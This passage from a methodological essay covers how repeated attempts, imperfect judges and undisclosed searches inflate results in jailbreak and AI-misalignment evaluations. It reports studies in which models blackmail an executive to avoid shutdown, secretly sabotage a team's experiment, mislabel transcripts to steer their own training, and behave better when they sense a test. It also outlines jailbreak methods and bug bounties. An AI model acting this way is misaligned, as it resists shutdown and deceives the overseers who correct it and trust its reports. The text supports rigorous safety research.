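Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The reported rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes for one model, compared with 76% and 16% for the other.

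False positives matter much more with repeated attempts, since the judge has *K* chances to make a mistake on each request. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one follows the same formula as the chance of at least one success, with the false-positive rate in place of *p*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at a 1% false-positive rate, 39.5% of the requests that never really succeed would be counted as successes within 50 attempts.

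Suppose that 20 of 100 requests succeed every time and the other 80 never do. The true ASR is 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. With a judge that recognises every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the reported ASR keeps rising:

| Attempts per request | Real successes | False successes | Reported ASR | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8% | 96% |
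| 10 | 20 | 7.6 | 27.6% | 72% |
| 50 | 20 | 31.6 | 51.6% | 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 50.7 | 70.7% | 28% |

The last column is the judge's precision, measured on requests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works in the example if the researcher measures precision after the search, on the requests that the judge counted as successes. If the researcher uses the 96% from single attempts to correct the result for 50 attempts, the corrected ASR will be about 50%, although the true ASR is 20%.

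A judge's error rate also depends on the kind of response. Gao compared a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier had a precision of 83.5% and recognised 97.4% of the harmful responses, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 83% of requests would have a false success within ten attempts. But *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) used the same classifier on an attack with many settings, and at 15 of those settings the classifier flagged none of 1,500 responses. A judge's error rate on one attack is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another. Errors may also cluster, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones, and false successes then build up more slowly than the formula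 predicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under several attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. The paper also reports that judges' accuracy was close to chance. However, another automated judge had already flagged all the labelled responses as harmful, so they were harder to classify than ordinary responses. They do resemble the responses that decide the result of a long search, because a search stops when the judge flags a response.

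The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of flagged responses are really harmful, a single one is weak evidence, but ten will include at least one harmful response 89% of the time if they are independent. They won't be independent if the model never complies with that request and the judge keeps making the same mistake, so a person should still read the response that is counted as a success. Stopping at the first flagged response also makes the search hard to rescore with a better judge. If that response was a false positive, the remaining attempts were never made, so there is no way to tell whether one of them would have worked.

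When there are many attempts, a judge's false-positive rate matters more than its overall agreement with people. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose its judge on this basis, using 100 responses that three experts had labelled. Several open judges agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, but one of them had a false-positive rate of 23%.

### One hundred repeats and three judges

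Nguyen and colleagues judged attack success in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. They also used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the model Qwen3-30B, which scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the average attack success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to these attacks and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

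They also sent 50 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, at a common default temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, all three scoring methods had given an ASR of zero. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge.

The 100% means only that every request had at least one response without a refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. The 50% is more credible but still uncertain. If the model judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce a 50% ASR even with no real successes. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated a success rate of about 42%, which suggests that most of the successes were real. But the check was informal and had no fixed criteria, and nobody has measured the model judge's error rate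 on these responses.

None of the eight attacks had scored above 30% on this model under the same judge. But the comparison is biased against the attacks, because the one that scored 30% was tested with only one response per request.

### Build a matched baseline

To find out what an attack adds, a researcher can run the whole evaluation again without the attack. This matched baseline is the red-teaming equivalent of a selection-matched null: it keeps the repeated attempts, the selection and the judge's mistakes, and removes only the effect under test. For example, suppose an attack runs three searches of up to three rounds each:

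| Part of the evaluation | With the attack | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 test requests | The same 50 |
| Attempts | 3 searches of up to 3 rounds, each with a new prompt | 3 runs of up to 3 rounds, each with the unmodified request |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.8, a fixed system prompt | The same |
| Stopping rule | A search ends when a guiding judge reports a success | The same |
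| Selection step | The guiding judge picks the best of the three last responses | The same |
| Final judge | A different model, with a fixed threshold | The same |

The stopping rule and the selection step are easy to overlook. If the attack sends only its most promising response to the final judge while the baseline sends all nine, the baseline has more chances of a false success. If the baseline instead sends one response at random, it has fewer chances than the attack.

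A matched baseline won't remove all the bias from the judge. An attack that produces strange or garbled responses may cause more false positives than plain repetition does, so the researcher should have people label a sample of flagged responses from both the attack and the baseline, without knowing which method produced each one.

Plain repetition is useless at temperature zero, because the model should give nearly the same response every time. He and colleagues ran all their target models at this setting, so their study has no plain-repetition baseline. Best-of-N is the closest substitute, since it randomly changes the prompt text and doesn't rely on randomness in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger baseline even at higher temperatures.

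The researcher should also keep the results for each request. Suppose the attack succeeds on 40 of 50 requests and the baseline on 30. If 12 requests succeeded only with the attack and 2 only with the baseline, the other 36 had the same outcome with both and don't help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. These results also show which requests didn't need the attack.

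### Searching over attack designs

A reported number of attempts per request doesn't include the work of designing the attack. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. They collected one response to each of 100 requests at each setting. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 15.9%. Every request succeeded with at least one setting.

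The 81% is the success rate at the best setting with one attempt per request. The 100% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 36 attempts, each at a different setting, so its advantage over the 81% could come from the extra attempts as well as the variety of settings. A matched baseline would send each request 36 times at the best setting, which might also succeed on nearly all of them. The 15.9% average depends on which settings the researchers included. Fifteen of the 36 never succeeded, and leaving those out would raise the average to 27.3%. Maple and colleagues propose reporting the best, average and combined figures together, along with the list of settings. This is more informative than the best figure alone if the report also gives the number of attempts behind each figure.

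The result for the best of 36 settings is also subject to the winner's curse, but the effect is probably small because only one other setting, at 80%, came close. Picking the higher-scoring of two equally good settings would inflate the result by about 2 points.

The inflation can be much larger when an attack adapts its wording to the test requests. An attack tuned on the 50 test requests may depend on details that other requests don't share. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish results on the requests used to develop an attack from results on new requests. They also distinguish a single prompt used for every request from a prompt tailored to each. As with steering vectors, the solution is to freeze the attack and test it on new requests. If the method is meant to tailor a prompt to each new request, the test should include the tailoring, and every response used for tailoring counts as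 an attempt.

### Real attackers can retry

Feng and colleagues argue that one-attempt tests underestimate the risk because real attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one harmful response. This is a good argument for reporting success within *K* attempts, but it doesn't justify leaving out *K* or comparing one attack's success within 392 attempts with another's success in one.

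The right *K* depends on the attacker. Someone running an open model on their own computer can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. Someone using a company's service faces rate limits and may lose their account after repeated harmful requests, which is why He and colleagues treat calls to the target as the main constraint. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can report the whole curve, or at least its values at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

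Success within *K* attempts also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy when the attacker wants a password and can try it out. It is harder when the attacker wants technical instructions, because someone who lacks the expertise to write them may not be able to find the one correct version among 100 plausible ones.

A high success rate from plain repetition weakens the evidence that an attack adds anything, but it also means the model is easier to misuse. If half of the harmful requests really do succeed within 100 unmodified attempts, a user can often get a harmful answer just by resending the request, without any jailbreaking skill. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know that success rate, even if researchers comparing two attacks use it only as a baseline.

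## Weigh a single reported jailbreak, or a report that none was found

Some red-teaming reports give no success rate. They contain only one jailbreak or striking transcript, or a statement that nobody broke the model. A verified jailbreak supports the claim that the model can be broken, however large the search was, but most readers also want to know how easily it could happen again, and they can't learn that from a single case.

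A single reported jailbreak can still have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

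### Five questions about a single case

1. How many attempts did the researchers make, including attempts with other prompts and models?
2. How did they choose this case? It may be typical of many successes or the most dramatic of a few.
3. Does the same prompt work again on fresh runs?
4. Who judged it a success, and by what rule?
5. Does a harmless version of the prompt produce the same behaviour?

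Public accounts of the Fable 5 case answer only some of these questions. Neither Anthropic nor Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report, gives the number of attempts. On the fifth question, Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the prompts were requests that software defenders make every day. Anthropic also gave the task to other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

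The case is therefore evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, but not that the gap gave attackers a new ability. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion and had itself shown Moussouris the report, so a test by someone with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

The fourth question matters because one scoring error can create a striking case. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 appeared to scheme, or covertly pursue goals that people did not intend. The detector had scored an empty file as a covert violation. The same kind of detector gave rates of 8% or less for another model, Minimax, because it counted only covert actions. According to a later classifier, Minimax responded 80 to 90% of the time, almost always openly.

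### One transcript after 3 tries or 30,000

Suppose a researcher sends a model the same prompt repeatedly and publishes one alarming reply. The reply is the same in both columns of this table, but the number of tries differs.

| | 3 tries | 30,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one such reply if the true rate is 20% | 49% | almost 100% |
| Chance of at least one if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
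| 95% interval for the rate if exactly one try succeeded | 0.8% to 91% | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400 |
| Expected false alarms if the judge wrongly flags 1 reply in 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3 |

A reported jailbreak after 3 tries is about 1,600 times more probable if the true rate is 20% than if it is 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 tries, it is almost equally probable at either rate, so it is hardly any reason to prefer the higher one. It also may not be real, since we would expect the judge to make three mistakes in a search of that size.

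If the researcher instead sent 30,000 different prompts once each, the one that worked could be a fluke or could work every time. Running it another 20 times would usually show which. Eighteen successes would show that the prompt is reliable, however long it took to find, while none would put its success rate below about 14%.

### Scenarios rewritten until the model misbehaves

Researchers can also search through fictional situations. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

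Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described the search in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If the model emailed the chief executive instead of resorting to blackmail, the researchers added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one looked best. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch mentions "iterating hundreds of prompts" to get Claude to blackmail.

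The 96% is therefore the blackmail rate in a scenario that the researchers developed because it produced blackmail. It doesn't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, or what share of similar scenarios would produce the same result.

The rates for other companies' models are less affected by the winner's curse. According to Lynch, the researchers tuned the prompts on Claude and then used them unchanged on the other models, which works much like a held-out test. Rates near 80% suggest that the scenario exploits something many models have in common, but they don't show that the models would behave the same way in a less contrived situation.

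Testing slightly different versions of the scenario would help to weigh the report. One outside tester found that the behaviour seemed to depend on a single line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without that line.

### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the replies

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In one of its examples, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence of language, but they had not measured how often such a combination would occur by chance. Confidence in the field collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

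Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research also relies too heavily on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

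Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of control conditions. Many studies report that a model sometimes departs from perfect behaviour, but random variation alone would cause occasional departures. A researcher could test whether a sinister story matters by keeping its structure and changing the subject. For example, a model instructed to recommend one dessert, then told that another is better, might waver between them. They consider this formally equivalent to many scheming results, in which a model wavers between two conflicting instructions, one of which happens to be about shutting down.

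According to Transformer, Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that Anthropic had clearly presented it as a stress test and not as normal use. He had earlier defended the study by arguing that a model trained to be harmless shouldn't commit blackmail even in an unrealistic scenario, so a single case is enough to show that the training failed.

Another reply is that rare failures matter when millions of people use a model. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation per million. A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases in that time. Ordinary testing would usually miss such failures, so researchers have to search for them.

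*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to estimate this risk from a small test. The researchers measure each test query's chance of producing the behaviour, fit a curve to the highest values, and extrapolate to the much larger number of queries in real use. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, so it doesn't hold for a scenario written to provoke the model.

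Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal possible worst cases, but compare them to a tennis player calling a good serve out, where a single call can't distinguish cheating from a mistake. They are right that a claim about a tendency needs repetition and controls, but the argument from scale is still a good reason to search for rare failures. The blackmail study was such a search, and its percentages apply only to the scenario it found. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, another LessWrong post, defends these searches and suggests measuring how long people need to produce the behaviour, so that the effort of the search becomes a result too.

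### An automated audit with a partial count

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) separated the search from the measurement. They invented scenarios, ran them with the auditing tool Petri, read the transcripts, and revised the scenarios. When they found a compelling case, they stopped revising the scenario and ran it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models.

In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might look safer only because nobody searched as hard for a version that would lead it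 to sabotage the experiment.

The repeated runs show that Gemini's sabotage was not a fluke. But Lynch and colleagues don't say how many scenarios they tried and abandoned, so a reader can't tell whether one scenario in three or one in 300 produces such behaviour.

Another of their experiments shows how a control can help when researchers have chosen the cases deliberately. They asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions in 18 transcripts. It had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When it was told that the opposite label would be penalised, the figure was 3.3%. Both conditions used the same transcripts, so an unusual selection can't by itself explain the difference, though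 it could make the effect larger than it would be on other subjects.

### When a wide search finds nothing

A wide search weakens the evidence from its best result, but it strengthens the evidence from a failure to find anything. Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

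(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. The upper limit on the rate is about 1% after 300 tries without a success, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. Even at the second limit, a million tries would produce about 100 successes on average.

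*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30, and also asks how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In red-teaming, a judge that detects only half of the successful jailbreaks doubles the limit from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

More tests won't help much if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 7%.

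### Why red-teaming rarely fits the rule

The rule of three requires independent tries with the same chance of success, and red-teaming usually violates both conditions.

Duplicated attempts count for less here too. A team that sends 50 prompts 20 times each at temperature zero makes 1,000 attempts but gets only about 50 distinct replies, so the limit is about 6%, not 0.3%.

Attackers also learn from their failures. A team might fail 999 times and then discover a method that works every time. An upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, calculated from those failures, would be far too low for the next thousand attempts.

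Skilled attackers choose what to try, so their attempts aren't a random sample of what users do. A thousand failures by experts are better evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak than a thousand failures by beginners, but the formula gives both the same limit. Neither result rules out success by someone more skilled.

A weak attacker can make an unsafe model look safe. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests AI agents for dangerous misuse, notes that automated auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to elicit harm, so they underestimate risk. A researcher can check whether the attackers are too weak by having them test an unprotected version of the model. If they fail there too, their failure against the protected version is poor evidence that the protection works.

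### A bug bounty and its later outcome

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty that offered outsiders payment for finding flaws in a prototype system of filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given.

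Attempts by the same person are closely related, so it makes more sense to apply the rule of three to participants than to attempts. None of the 183 participants succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed in a similar time.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions, which ended in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four teams passed all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate ones.

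The first bounty had not ruled this out. At a rate of 1.6%, we would expect five or six of the 339 participants to succeed. The comparison is rough, because the questions had changed and some participants worked in teams.

The definition of success matters as much as the number of participants. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first bounty for focusing on universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. The public challenge supports his criticism, because two teams got through every level without a universal jailbreak. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out that an attacker got every answer.

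The filters were still useful. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Because the attacks usually worked without the filters, their low success rate against them is evidence that the filters helped.

There are similar negative reports about later systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got the defended model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended one. Before Fable 5's release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June.

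Hours of red-teaming aren't really comparable, because attackers differ in skill and methods. If they were, 1,000 hours without a success would rule out only rates above about three successes per 1,000 hours. The first bounty's 3,000 hours would have ruled out rates above about one per 1,000 hours, and the public challenge still produced a universal jailbreak. The 1,000-hour figure alone therefore gives no reason to think that Fable 5 was harder to break than the earlier system.

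## Disclose the search

Readers can correct a result for the search behind it only if the researchers describe that search, and researchers often leave out the most useful facts. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these papers, 74% reported at least some of the best settings found, but only 14% explained how the search was done, 10% gave the number of settings tried, and 8% gave the ranges searched.

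### A disclosure another researcher can check

A full disclosure has nine parts:

1. The space searched, meaning every option the search could have used.
2. The candidates scored, with a file that has one row for each.
3. The rule that picked the winner, and the data it used.
4. The rule that ended the search.
5. The runs left out, the reasons, and whether anyone had already seen their scores.
6. The distribution of all the scores.
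7. The best score as a function of the number of tries.
8. The winner's result on untouched data.
9. The null, including what the researchers randomised and which steps they repeated.

This is how a team might fill it in for an invented study of sycophancy:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding one vector makes the model agree less often with users' false statements |
| Space | 3 sets of example pairs × 8 layers × 5 strengths |
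| Scored | All 120 settings, plus about 20 tried by hand before logging began |
| Selection | Largest fall in agreement on 200 validation questions, one judge |
| Stopping | One complete sweep |
| Left out | 14 settings with garbled text, under a rule fixed beforehand |
| All scores | 106 falls: mean 2 points, standard deviation 4.6, typical standard error 3.5 (file attached) |
| Best against tries | Expected best 2 points after 1 try, 9 after 10, 12 after 50; observed best 14 |
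| Untouched data | 400 new questions, used once: fall of 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) |
| Null | Whole sweep repeated 99 times with randomly swapped pairs; 2 winners reached 14 points (*p* = 0.03) |

A second researcher can check much of this without running the model. The options give 120 combinations, and removing 14 leaves 106, so the file should have 106 eligible rows with the reported winner at the top. The researcher can also use the scores to estimate how much the winner's score will drop on new questions. Noise with a standard error of 3.5 accounts for about 58% of the variance in the scores, so roughly 42% of the winner's 12-point lead over the mean should be real. The winner should therefore fall by about 7 points, close to the 6 that the team found.

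For other kinds of study, some of the entries change:

| Part | Circuit study | Red-teaming study |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 144 heads × 3 effect scores × 2 ways of replacing activations | 12 attack templates, up to 20 attempts per request |
| Scored | 864 effects | 12,000 responses to 50 requests, including refusals |
| Stopping | Every head scored once under each option | All 20 attempts made, even after a success |
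| Best against tries | Largest effect among 1, 10 and 144 heads | Success within 1, 5 and 20 attempts |
| Untouched data | Prompts from a template not used in the search | 50 new requests, with people reading every flagged response |
| Null | All 864 effects recomputed after swapping the sides of random prompt pairs | The unmodified requests, with the same attempts, stopping rule and judge |

### Five formats compared

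Researchers have several established ways to disclose a search, and each covers only some of these parts.

| Format | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Which choices came before the results | Earlier tries, and tests that can't fail |
| Registered report | The same, with a journal's promise to publish any result | The search that produced the candidate |
| Append-only log | What the team ran, including failures | Anything run outside the log |
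| Multiverse or specification curve | How far the result depends on the listed options | Options nobody listed |
| Expected-best curve | How the best score grows with the number of tries | Luck in the scores, and adaptive search |

### Plans filed in advance

Mahale, who ran the 15,840 versions of a circuit search described earlier, preregistered the plan as a dated entry in a public code repository and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Any later change went into an append-only file, with the date and a note on whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. Readers need that note because a change made before seeing a result can't have been chosen to improve it.

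A result can be misleading even when the study followed its plan. Mahale had predicted that written claims about the circuits would disagree more often than the circuits' answers to individual examples, by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, so the prediction passed. But Mahale also reports that, among circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes.

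A test can also be impossible to fail, even if its threshold was fixed in advance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical tests for a complete explanation of a very small model. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five models trained from different seeds. McCann replaced it with a method that gave more than 0.9995, but the new method was bound to pass because, apart from rounding, it calculates the measured effect itself. McCann acknowledges this and adds that only one of the four tests was substantive for the original model, which failed that test at 1.74 times the permitted value.

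McCann describes a change to the training penalty as the project's one deviation from its earlier plan. But the new prediction method was also a deviation by the paper's own account, as was the decision to derive the explanation from the trained weights instead of writing it by hand. All three changes are in the paper, but readers have to assemble the list themselves. A dated file like Mahale's would have kept them together.

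The feature study *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an unusually full account of the seven changes its researchers made after their first result. They had fixed their specification on 1 September 2026 and committed to withdrawing the claim if the interval for the main difference included zero. The changes raised that difference from 39 to 45 percentage points. They included a new definition of a feature's label and three controls per feature instead of one.

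For some changes, the paper also reports what the result would have been under the alternative. With only one control per feature, for example, the final difference would have been 43 points. Seven optional changes allow up to 128 versions of the analysis, so a few alternatives can't show how much the whole set of changes mattered. But the first result already supported the claim, so the revisions probably didn't create the effect.

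In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect the data. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes much of the incentive to hide a failure. The format suits the last step of a search, when a team has frozen a steering vector and wants to test it on new questions. But reviewers learn little about how the team found the vector unless the team also submits a log of the search. Waiting for approval is also a drawback, because a model can be out of date within months.

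### Logs that keep the failures

An append-only log records runs as they happen. Luo and colleagues, whose SteerCheck tests appear above, published a list of 19 stages of their project. The list includes a preregistered study in which both effects were the opposite of what they expected, and a claim they withdrew after collecting 59,292 records.

Such a list can expose problems that a polished paper would leave out. At one stage, Luo and colleagues tested a rule for detecting effects that they had planted in a model. The first version detected 6 of 18. The second detected all 18 and correctly rejected six cases with no effect, but they tested it on the same cases as the first. The list shows that they revised the rule after it had failed on those cases, so its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. A reader who saw only the second result would not know about the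 revision.

A good log also makes missing entries easy to detect. In SteerCheck's later experiments, each log should contain the real vector, its reverse, and 999 null vectors from each of three families, or 2,999 entries. A program checks that each entry appears exactly once. Luo and colleagues also published a hash of each log, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

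A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since its publication, but not that the file was complete. Someone could run 50 extra settings on another computer and never record them. The precautions can also fail. Luo and colleagues disclose that someone opened a file whose seal was meant to record when the team first looked at it. The team noted this instead of reconstructing the seal.

### Curves over settings and budgets

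A specification curve displays the results of a multiverse analysis. The researcher sorts the results, usually from smallest to largest, and marks which options produced each one. If all the large effects come from one scoring rule, the reader can see this.

The curve can mislead if some options rarely produce a result. Mahale's rule for choosing circuit size rejected 0.3% of the specifications that used one score and 78% of those that used another, so the first score dominates the curve. One of the seven search objectives crashed in all 220 of its runs. Mahale left it unrepaired and reported the failure, along with the rejection rate for each score. The analysis covers only the options in one software library and leaves out at least one defensible way of removing connections. A multiverse also can't replace a log, because it doesn't record what the researcher tried first.

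Dodge and his co-authors proposed the expected-best curve in 2019 to show how much a result owes to the size of the search. Suppose a team has scored *B* randomly chosen settings. The expected best score from *n* random tries is

Σ *v* × [P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*],

where the sum runs over the different scores *v*, and P is the share of the *B* scores that meet the condition. The first term in the brackets is the chance that all *n* tries score at most *v*. Subtracting the chance that they all score below *v* leaves the chance that the best is exactly *v*.

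For example, suppose four settings score 2, 4, 6 and 10. The chance that the best of two tries is 10 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, and the chances for 6, 4 and 2 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The expected best score is therefore about 7.1, compared with the average, 5.5, for one try.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers tried 50 random settings each for a simple classifier and a neural network. The best classifier scored 39.8% and the best neural network scored 40.5%, but with fewer than ten tries, the classifier had the higher expected best score. In another experiment, the expected best score matched a question-answering model's published score only after 55 tries, or about 18 days of computing on one graphics processor. The model's creators had not reported how much they had searched.

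The formula allows the same setting to be drawn twice, which makes the estimate too low on average. Averaging over all pairs of different settings in the small example gives 7.7 instead of 7.1. This unbiased version is the general form of the earlier formula for success within *K* attempts. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) found that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample. It also picked the worse of two models more often when each had 15 to 30 tries, so the paper recommends the original formula. For an attack success rate averaged over many requests, the unbiased version is the better choice, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

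The curve is itself uncertain. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives the first valid confidence bands for it, and notes that the common method of resampling the scores doesn't produce valid ones.

An expected-best curve is still subject to the winner's curse. For the 100 useless steering directions in the first section, it would rise from about zero at one try towards 12.5 points at 100, which might look like steady progress. The team should therefore draw a second curve for the null candidates. The formula assumes independent random tries, so it doesn't apply to a search where each try builds on the last.

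### What conferences and journals ask for

Authors submitting to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, can choose "Negative Results" as their type of contribution. NeurIPS also rejects without review any paper that omits the conference's checklist on reproducibility, transparency and research ethics.

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, strongly encourages authors to share their data and code but doesn't require it. If they haven't shared something that others need to reproduce the work, the reviewers should say so in the abstract they write for readers. The journal wants more negative results, including refutations of published findings. But it declines interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and attack results that don't engage with theory. Many of the searches discussed here would therefore have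 to be published elsewhere.

These policies help, but sharing code can still leave the search undisclosed. A repository can reproduce a winning vector perfectly without recording the other 119 settings. A publication slot for negative results also differs from a registered report, because its reviewers already know the result when they decide whether to accept a paper.

### Objections to disclosure

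The most common objection, that nobody can plan exploration, is true, but most of the nine parts need only a record, and a researcher can explore freely before fixing the final test. Even an adaptive search can sometimes give a valid average. In Asiaee's method, a program draws a share 1 − *α* of its tests from the original mix and the rest from wherever it predicts failures. It then multiplies each result by a weight, which is the test's probability under the original mix divided by the probability with which the program chose it. With *α* = 0.5, this weight never exceeds 2. Asiaee recommends reporting *α* and how the program chose the extra tests. A person following hunches has no such probabilities to record, but can at least label the result exploratory and give the date they froze the final candidate.

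Keeping a log takes time, especially when several people have to agree on a format. Saving the scores is easy because the search program has already calculated them. Most of the work is cleaning the records and explaining them to outsiders. A team that can't do all this could publish the number of candidates, the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and the standard error of a typical score. Those four numbers were enough to predict the steering result in the example above.

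People also forget informal tries, such as a prompt they tested once and abandoned. An approximate count is still useful because the expected highest score grows slowly with the number of tries. If a researcher remembers that there were between 50 and 200 independent tries, the best score among useless candidates would average between 2.2 and 2.7 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction is more sensitive to the count and would differ by a factor of four across the same range. The researcher can report the range and calculate the p-value from a test on new data.

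Gaming is harder to prevent. A team could file ten private plans and publish only the one that worked, or fill a multiverse analysis with options that all give the same answer. Disclosure still makes cheating riskier, because the team has to make specific false statements that a colleague or a leaked file could contradict. For an important claim, the best protection is a test that the team doesn't control. The team can send the frozen candidate to an outside group, which tests it once on its own data and publishes the result. This requires much less disclosure than a full log, and it works even if the team's log is false.

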